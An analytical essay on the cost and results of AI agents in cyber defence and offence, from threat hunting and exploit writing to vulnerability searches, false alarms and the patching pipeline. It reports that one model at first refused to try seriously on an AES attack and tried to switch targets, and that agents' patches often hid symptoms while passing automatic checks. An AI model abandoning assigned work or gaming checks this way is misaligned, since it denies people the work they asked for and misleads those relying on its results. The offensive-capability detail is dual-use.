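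Threat hunting is harder than triage because the agent has no alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to mark the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly marked an average of 3.8% of them. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 93.9% on the Splunk contest. Opus 4.8 is a stronger model, but it also had questions that specified what to look for. With only one score per model, we can't tell whether the models in the benchmark were too weak or stopped too early, so we learn less from this result about the effect of budget than about how much a good question helps.

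### Live defence and evasion

On a live network, the defender also has to keep up with the logs as they arrive. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested automated defence on two simulated company networks that also controlled industrial equipment. When models read the raw logs, even the best was 3.7 times too slow to keep up, and 96% of what it flagged was wrong. Running it for a year would have cost $37 million.

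An operator could make up some of the missing speed by running several copies of the model in parallel, and the cost would drop if token prices kept falling. But about 25 false alarms for every real finding would still make the output useless, and splitting the logs between copies would make it harder to connect events from the same attack.

Boboila and colleagues solved most of this by changing what the model reads. Ordinary software first extracts possible signs of an intrusion and groups them by the account or machine behind them. This cut the annual cost by a factor of 18,000, to about $2,000. Fixed rules then respond at once to familiar attacks, and the model handles the ones the rules can't settle. In one test, the attacker kept returning with a stolen password. The rules alone ended the session each time, but the attacker got back in. The model had a record of the earlier responses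 and blocked the password itself. So the model could do useful work on a small budget once it had the right facts in a usable form.

Attackers also face a verification problem when they try to avoid detection. Irregular's short exercises compare two generations of OpenAI's models rather than two budgets, but they show a striking contrast between skills.

| Exercises | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
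| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra also did much better on Irregular's longer attacks and its tests with real systems, so evasion was the only skill that hardly improved. If a much better model barely helped with evasion, a larger budget for the same model probably won't help much either, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

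Irregular doesn't explain the result. One likely cause is the lack of a verifier, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked but may not be able to tell whether defenders have noticed the intrusion. A smaller possible cause is that Astra lacks a technique needed for the two short exercises, out of 22, that it never solved. Both must be about evasion, since Astra succeeded every time at the two skills other than evasion.

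## Searches of real software and what they cost

When agents search real software for unknown flaws, nobody knows beforehand how many there are or how many tokens it will take to find one. Several researchers, companies and one government have published what their searches cost. Some of these figures cover only the run that succeeded, and hardly any include the cost of having people choose the target and check the results.

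### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Heelan's QuickJS experiment began with a zero-day that one of his agents had found. He had agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for it in six scenarios with different protections and goals. They wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two. Heelan allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, and the agents solved most of the challenges in less than an hour.

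In the hardest challenge, Heelan turned on several modern protections and removed the interpreter's own functions for reaching the file system. The agent still had to write a given text to a given file. GPT-5.2 did this in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, for about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. The 30-million-token limit would have stopped the successful run too early.

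Heelan adds two caveats. QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do. The full sequences of steps were new, but none defeated a protection in a fundamentally new way. The first caveat is more serious, because an attacker doesn't need a new technique while the known gaps stay open.

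Later tests on Firefox partly address it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Anthropic's models to exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was repeated. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, so an attacker would have needed a further step to take over a user's machine.

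Carlini and colleagues also reported the cost of two exploits for known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. The team chose these two as the best demonstrations. Mythos Preview had picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 and succeeded on more than half of the 40. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the cost per success was less than twice the cost of an attempt. Both exploits needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant.

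Agents can still get stuck at this stage. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used agents with a fuzzer to find around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel. For one crash, the agent worked out the cause in several hours without help, then spent two days failing to get past a protection that stopped the exploit. A human expert saw that an unrelated networking component could delay the critical event. The agent then completed the remaining steps, and Google paid a $10,000 bounty for the exploit.

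Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. But their agent used Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two to four Linux flaws into a working exploit. A better model might therefore have supplied the missing idea, though more tokens for Opus 4.6 probably wouldn't have, judging by the agent's two days of failure.

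### The lucky run and the whole search

Finding a flaw in the first place usually takes many more runs. Carlini and colleagues searched with a simple scaffold that gave Mythos Preview the program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Each agent then concentrated on a different file, with the highest-rated files searched first. A final agent checked whether the reported flaws were real and important.

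About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. One of them found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If no other run found the flaw, paying for a single run would have given about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

The $20,000 also bought several dozen other findings. If there were about 50, each cost up to $400. A defender can use all of them, because each one is something to fix. An attacker may need only the most serious flaw, and would pay closer to the full $20,000 for it.

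Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed, along with several other flaws. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the old flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, so the result supports the idea that returns rise again when a better searcher takes over, then diminish as before.

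The UK government ran a broader search of its own code, described in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. At weekly in-person events over a month, teams from nine organisations scanned public code with leading AI models. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical, including one that let an outsider run code on a system supporting a major digital service by posting a comment. Others were already known, and safeguards limited the harm they could do. The cost per new, serious flaw was therefore higher than £32, but the government doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate it.

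The token bill also excludes staff time. If 20 people had each spent four days on the trial at £400 a day, their time would have cost £32,000, more than twice as much as the tokens. One team used six agents in sequence, each challenging the one before, and a person still checked every line. Another ran conventional scanners first and had models investigate the results. The government found that badly planned runs wasted tokens on unimportant targets, and that the best findings depended heavily on experts who knew how to break the problem down.

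The government publishes much of the code it writes, so attackers could have searched the same code. Publication also made the search easier for defenders, who could send the code to AI companies with little extra review. This code had gone through extensive checks before release, so a search of closed code might find more for the same money. The government plans to include closed code in a second phase.

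### A $100,000 attack on a signature scheme

Some searches look for flaws in mathematics. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack but are much weaker than their designers believed.

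The model worked with one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattices, the kind of mathematics behind HAWK. The researcher mostly helped with project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Several agents worked together. A single agent might have abandoned the key idea, because the first to consider it rejected it as infeasible before a second found a way to make it work.

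Human cryptographers had done much of the preparation. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later that week. The $100,000 therefore bought the last step of a line of research, and Ducas says finding the right direction is harder. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, says the attack applied known tools more thoroughly but used no fundamentally new mathematics.

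That may not reassure users of other schemes. Few people are trained to examine those schemes, so the literature probably contains unfinished attacks of this kind on many of them. An agent can work through these attacks without anyone paying an expert's salary.

Anthropic spent about the same amount on a second attack, against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method. The attack has no practical effect, but it shows that checking a result can take longer than finding it. The model worked for about a week and wrote a billion tokens of output. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. They could check the HAWK attack by running it, because it recovered keys from a weakened test version within hours. The AES attack would take far too long to run, so they had to check the argument.

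The AES work also required a persistent human. The model at first refused to try seriously because it considered progress impossible, and it later tried to switch to a different cipher. The researcher's replies contained almost no mathematics, but they kept the agent working on a target it would have given up, which a larger token budget alone would not have done.

### Cheap models in a good system

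AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws, argues that such searches don't need an expensive model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving smaller models the code that contained two of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had found. One was the OpenBSD flaw, and the other was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, that let a remote attacker take full control of a server. All eight models he tested recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

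However, Fort had shown the models the right function, often with hints such as to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He says this makes their scores an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unaided search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, raises the same objection. In a reply to the essay, Fort distinguishes these "toy experiments" from the results of AISLE's full system.

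After a reader's challenge, he also tested six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. He assigned the grades for the OpenBSD flaw himself.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Analysis of the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
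| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Three of the six models reported a flaw every time, whether or not it was there, so their perfect detection scores don't show whether they could tell the two versions apart. GPT-OSS-120b did well on everything in the table, which is stronger evidence for Fort's argument, but Fort had still chosen the code it examined.

Fort's second test, described in *System Over Model*, removed most of this help. A scanner sent every file in a project to a cheap model, prompted it to list possible flaws, and had it review its own findings in several rounds. The scanner ran no code and didn't select which files to check. Over ten hours, it scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scans of FreeBSD and OpenBSD and all the comparison tests cost less than $100 in total.

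Hundreds of FreeBSD findings survived the automatic review. Fort and his coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. So a cheap model can find new bugs in a large, well-maintained program without anyone pointing it to the right file. It is less clear how serious these bugs are, and nobody reviewed most of the findings.

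The scan doesn't show that the cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, would have found the flaw that Mythos Preview found. Fort tested that separately by running the scanner on the one file known to contain the flaw, and the model found it in two of three runs. He argues that scanning the whole kernel would give the same result because the scanner handles each file independently. That is reasonable for detection, but in a full scan the flaw would also have to stand out among hundreds of other findings.

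Fort's price comparison is weaker. He compares the cheap model's cost with a figure of tens of thousands of dollars for finding the FreeBSD flaw, but Carlini and colleagues give no cost for that search. Their figure of just under $20,000 is for OpenBSD. Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, and Fort's scanner doesn't attempt to write exploits.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both appeared to miss the flaw. The first had invented a safety check that wasn't in the code, and the second found the flaw but dropped it during the review rounds. When clearbluejar repeated the step where each had failed, the first model found the flaw in 17 of 17 runs and the second kept it in 11 of 14, so a second attempt would probably have been enough to catch it.

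Repeating the scan didn't solve the problem of false alarms. The first model's original run produced 30 final findings, and clearbluejar judged only one to be a real defect, unrelated to the flaw he was looking for. An added step that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar gave this step the FreeBSD flaw, the step kept it in all five runs. All the work, including failed experiments, cost about $12.

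These results support Fort's claim that the system matters. The UK government similarly concluded from its trial that many models at or near the leading edge scan code about equally well when the system around them is good. That finding doesn't extend to the smallest models. Fort concedes that his scanner would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He chose his one OpenSSL test case partly because the models detected it most reliably.

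AISLE also says that its full system found FreeBSD flaws that Anthropic did not find or report. But Mythos Preview did not necessarily miss those flaws, because Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were still reporting further FreeBSD flaws privately. AISLE does not claim to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

### The price of false alarms

A scan that costs little to run can still be expensive to use, because someone has to check its warnings. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* compared five specialised AI detectors, two general-purpose agents and four conventional tools on 24 active open-source projects and modules. It classified 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings it analysed, or 92%, as false. An AI agent did much of the labelling, and people checked samples. False-alarm rates varied widely among the tools, and the best were about 9% for C and C++ code and 32% for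 Java.

The most expensive scan in the study cost $1,247.66 for one project. It used 225 million input tokens and 38 million output tokens with Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model. The bill equals the full price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with no discount for cached text, so a better-designed system might have cost less. The slowest scan, with GPT-4, took over three days.

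Checking a scan's warnings can cost more than the scan itself. Suppose a scan costs $100 and produces 100 warnings, of which 8% are real. If a security engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour on each warning, checking them all costs $5,000. The total is then about $640 per real flaw, of which only $12.50 pays for tokens. Halving the number of false alarms would save nearly half the total, compared with about 1% for halving the price of tokens.

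In 63% of the false alarms, the tools misjudged the role of some point in the code, for example by treating it as a place where untrusted data enters. In 15%, they cut off relevant parts of the program. A larger token budget may help with the missing context, but it won't necessarily correct the misjudgements.

Stronger models that can run the program do much better. On FFmpeg, a memory-checking tool automatically confirmed Mythos Preview's findings, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives. The tool can't provide this near-perfect check for flaws that make a program break its own rules without misusing memory. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers a wider range of flaws, with results from more than 1,000 open-source projects. By its own estimate, Mythos Preview found 23,019 flaws, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from independent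 security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real.

The model was less accurate about severity. Only 62.4% of the checked reports were high or critical. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, the reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating 89% of the time. Anthropic gives no cost for this search, so the cost per confirmed flaw at this scale is unknown.

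### Whether bigger budgets found more

None of these searches raised the token budget step by step while keeping the model and target the same. Heelan cites OpenAI's Aardvark, a project that uses agents to find flaws, as evidence that using more tokens finds more and better bugs, but he gives no figures. His own experiment is consistent with this, since he could keep solving harder challenges by using more tokens until he reached his budget limit. But the difficulty and the budget rose together, so the experiment can't show how quickly returns diminish on a single target.

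Published comparisons more often change the model than the budget. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third of five severity levels once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets. Anthropic also reports that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier release with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have spent more on the search with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic doesn't say what either search cost.

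*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on attacking 13 real Android apps, with two attempts at each task and two hours per attempt. Automatic checks recorded whether the agents had broken an app's own security rules, such as which program may report a phone's location to a smart home. Building and running the test uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, 12 of which the developers have confirmed so far.

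Zhang and colleagues plot success against cost, but each point represents a different agent under the same time limit, so the plot doesn't show how one agent's success changes with spending. Three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, so many further attempts would probably find the same flaws again. When the agents had no source code, three of the five each found a vulnerability that the other four missed. An operator with a larger budget may therefore gain more by paying for a different model than for another attempt by the same one.

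Unsuccessful searches are rarely published. One exception is Mythos Preview's attempt to break into Linux remotely. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. An average OpenBSD run cost at most $20, and at that rate 3,000 scans would cost $60,000. Heelan has asked AI companies to publish more results of this kind, including how many tokens they used on a hard target and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. Without such results, readers can't tell whether a $20,000 success is typical or whether most similar searches found nothing.

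Experts also chose most of the targets. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because a tool can verify them and partly because their team knew how to exploit them. Both reasons favour searches where extra tokens are likely to help. But the model selected which files to examine first within each program, so experts had less to do once they had picked the target.

Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, the cost or the targets. The engineers also worked alongside security specialists at the company that built the model, so a beginner working alone may not get the same results.

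## From a reported flaw to a repaired system

A flaw stays dangerous until the machines running the faulty software get a corrected version. Six steps usually come between the report and the repair, and extra tokens speed up some of them far more than others.

| Step | What has to happen | What usually sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Someone reproduces the flaw | Tokens if a test can show the flaw, otherwise human attention |
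| Triage | Maintainers decide whether it is a security problem and how serious it is | Human attention |
| Writing a patch | Someone changes the code | Tokens for simple flaws, human attention for others |
| Review | Someone checks that the patch works and breaks nothing | Human attention |
| Release | The project publishes a corrected version | Waiting for release and disclosure dates |
| Installation | Every user installs it | Waiting for tests, permission and a convenient time |

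Maintainers look after a software project, and in open-source projects many are volunteers. Repairing one flaw takes as long as all six steps combined, but the slowest step limits how many flaws a project can repair each week. A project that can write 100 patches a week but review only ten will release ten.

### Confirmation and triage

The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, ran a bug bounty for seven years, paying outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. It paid over $90,000 for 81 discoveries, according to AISLE. By January 2026, worthless AI-generated reports had made the program unmanageable. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) describes seven submissions that arrived within 16 hours. None identified a vulnerability, though some identified real bugs. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty on 1 February to remove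 the incentive for badly researched reports.

The worthless reports disappeared, but the total kept rising. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and that 15–16% of them turned out to be vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the AI reports began. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the improvement in quality mainly to better tools, because many other projects saw the same change. Ending the bounty may also have discouraged some bad reports. In late October, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly message of 24 October 2026.

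A good report can take longer to handle than a bad one. Stenberg estimates in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that assessing an issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but when a correct report involves a strange combination of settings, they must decide whether any real program would use it.

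In November, Anthropic scanned curl at the project's request and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly reported a problem in 91% of cases and a vulnerability in 11%. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it described.

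The Linux kernel's private security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most are correct, but many researchers run the same tools on the same code and can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend time pointing people to fixes that are weeks old.

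Both projects responded by handling more reports in public. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to post flaws of low or medium severity openly. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes this will spread the work among more people, though he doesn't expect it to reduce the work per report. He accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to use the flaws. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the kernel's new rules also send flaws found with AI through the public process. Keeping such a flaw secret gives little protection when anyone with the same tool can find it the next day.

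### How far the findings get

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search of widely used software, gives figures for several steps at once. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had recorded the following for open-source projects by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
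| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without outside review. It calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step, and the figures support this, since outside firms have reviewed only 17% of the findings. Maintainers have patched 12% of what they received. That share will probably rise because many reports are recent. It may also be an undercount, since Anthropic can miss fixes that projects don't announce.

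However, the models are still finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches about two months earlier. Since then, the models have reported about 11,800 more possible flaws and maintainers have patched about 210, or one for every 57 reported.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questioned the quality of the findings. At the time, Anthropic's detailed public ledger showed only 202 fixes and 245 withdrawn findings. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers who trust the model's ratings may therefore fix less urgent flaws first.

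### Ten times as many reports

Suppose a project receives 40 reports a week and its reviewers can handle 50. If 15% of the reports are real vulnerabilities, as at curl in the spring, the reviewers confirm six a week and have time to spare. AI then raises the number of reports to 400 a week, and the share of real ones stays the same. After t weeks the backlog is

(400 − 50) × t = 350t

After ten weeks, 3,500 reports are waiting. If the reviewers read them in order of arrival, a new report waits 70 weeks. Each week's new reports include 60 real vulnerabilities, but the 50 reports the reviewers read each week contain only 7.5 on average. A tenfold increase in findings has raised the number of confirmed vulnerabilities by 25%.

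| Situation | Reports per week | Real vulnerabilities among them | Confirmed per week | Growth of backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 40 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ten times as many reports | 400 | 60 | 7.5 | 350 |
| An AI filter removes 300 false reports | 100 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| The filter, and twice as many reviewers | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In this example, spending tokens on filtering lets the same reviewers achieve four times as much, but only if the filter keeps every real vulnerability. At curl, the hard part was deciding which real bugs mattered for security, and Stenberg considers AI weak at that. Even with a perfect filter, the project would have 60 patches to write, review and release each week, ten times as many as before.

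### Writing the patch

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested how much of this work automated systems could do on their own. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams ran their systems for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source projects. Organisers had planted flaws in most of them, usually modelled on older flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Nobody could intervene once the systems were running. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. The organisers checked the patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

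| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The percentages come from DARPA and the counts from ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Both combine the results of all seven teams, so no single system did this well. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which would lower the final's percentages to 77% and 61%. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and patched 11. A later review raised these counts to 25 and 12.

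The average patch took 45 minutes, and DARPA put the average cost per successful task at about $152. That isn't the cost of repairing a flaw, because a task could be an input, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's report or a bundle of these, and seven teams often succeeded on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 includes all the duplicate work, so one good system working alone should cost less.

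The teams had $945,000 available and used only 38% of it. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (a different paper from the *SoK* on vulnerability records mentioned earlier), Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the contest scores to stability. The network tool Wireshark, for example, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled and probably brought down two of the leading systems, which a larger token budget wouldn't have helped.

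The systems were also hard to reuse. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. After Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared finding, exploiting and patching flaws in the same software. It used 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task, the agent had to find a flaw without being told where it was. In the Exploit and Patch tasks, it received details of one flaw and had to attack or repair it. Each agent had up to three attempts.

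| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Token cost, Detect | Token cost, Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $123 | $45 |
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $70 | $21 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $185 | $82 |
| Simple scaffold with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $203 | $66 |

The costs appear to cover all 40 flaws. If so, Codex with o3 cost about $25 per flaw found and $1.25 per flaw patched. Many of the repairs were small. One system let a user delete another organisation's project, and the agent fixed it by adding one condition to a database command. The first three agents also had tools designed for editing code, which probably explains why they did better at patching than at exploiting.

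These scores come from models now far behind the best ones, so they probably underestimate what agents can do today. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from working projects. Some patches that Anthropic's scanner proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. AI has become a major source of fixes in the Linux kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that BPF, which runs small user-supplied programs in the kernel, recently received more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

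### Checking the patch

An exploit is easier to verify than a patch because it has to work only once. A patch has to stop every input that could trigger the flaw and still let the program handle every legitimate one, and testing cannot cover them all.

BountyBench accepts a patch if the original exploit now fails and the software passes its tests. Its designers acknowledge that such a patch may leave part of the flaw in place or break something the tests don't cover. Cen Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave two ordinary patching agents the 63 planted flaws from the DARPA final and inputs that triggered them. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a similar model. Experts then examined the patches that passed every automatic check.

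| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Wrong on expert review | Model cost | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | $120 | One person-week |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | $222 | One person-week |

Some patches hid the symptom without correcting the cause. For example, an agent might stop an infinite loop by setting an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches closed one path to the flaw but left another open. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

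If an expert costs $100 an hour, the week spent checking Claude Code's patches cost $4,000. Each of the 33 correct patches then cost about $3.60 in model use and $121 in checking.

More attempts don't solve this problem. Suppose an attempt produces a correct patch with probability r and a wrong patch that passes the checks with probability w. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will submit a wrong patch with probability

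w / (r + w)

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance (r) of producing a correct patch that passes the checks and a 10% chance (w) of producing a wrong patch that passes. A third of the accepted patches are then wrong, however large the budget. On a harder flaw, where r is 2% and w is still 10%, 83% of them are wrong. A larger budget makes it more likely that some patch passes, but only better checks or a better model reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

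Some of those better checks can be done with more tokens and computing time. The more accurate systems in the DARPA final tested each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticise the fix. About 16% of the winning team's patches were wrong, and 21% of the runner-up's. Those rates are lower than the reference agents', but still too high for a maintainer to accept the patches without reading them.

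Publishing a fix can also create more work. According to Stenberg, as soon as curl announces a vulnerability and its fix, many researchers have their models search for omissions in the fix and for similar mistakes elsewhere. This catches incomplete fixes, but it sends another round of reports to the same few people.

### Projects that kept up

Mozilla shipped 271 fixes in one Firefox release, and companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic explains that these companies were mostly repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordination with outsiders. A company can also assign more staff when the backlog grows. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch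 on average.

The Linux kernel has both volunteer and paid developers, and they now fix far more flaws per release than they used to. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws each that were listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Release 7.2 fixed over 1,500, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. The kernel's developers assign CVE numbers even to flaws that may turn out to be harmless, so the rise doesn't mean that three times as many dangerous flaws existed. But it suggests that the people who write and review fixes can handle much more work than before. The figures don't show whether reports grew even faster.

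Reports that arrive with a good patch save the most effort. Before the bounty closed, curl accepted 24 code changes from AISLE's system, and AISLE also found five vulnerabilities in curl. Torvalds has asked researchers to submit a patch with each finding, and Kroah-Hartman does this with his own AI system, taking responsibility for the code. Curl's team fixed 30 of the 41 genuine problems from November's 45 reports within two weeks, but Stenberg says all the key maintainers feel overloaded.

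### Release and installation

A finished patch may have to wait for the project's next release. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch is available, so that users can update before attackers learn the details. Anthropic shortens this to a target of seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Releases are becoming more frequent. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, is moving to a two-week cycle for its stable updates.

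Installation can take much longer. In August 2025, an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the DARPA contest, said that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, while other sectors take 60 to 90 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports these figures without explaining how they were measured, and they predate the surge in findings. Anthropic said in May 2026 that patched software was reaching users much faster, but its examples show software companies releasing more patches, not customers installing them.

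Suppose a flaw takes two weeks to patch and the patch takes another 60 to 90 days to install, for a total of 74 to 104 days. If an agent wrote the patch in 45 minutes and people could review it immediately, the total would fall by only 13–19%. For a hospital that needs 491 days to install the patch, it would fall by less than 3%.

Attackers can move faster than that. Root, a company that sells patched software, cites a flaw in the messaging program Apache ActiveMQ that attackers were using nine days after its disclosure. An organisation that needed 60 days to install the patch would have been exposed for 51 days after the attacks began. One case from a company selling a remedy doesn't establish the usual delay. But Mythos Preview took less than a day to produce each of its exploits for two known Linux flaws, so exploits can be built in far less than nine days.

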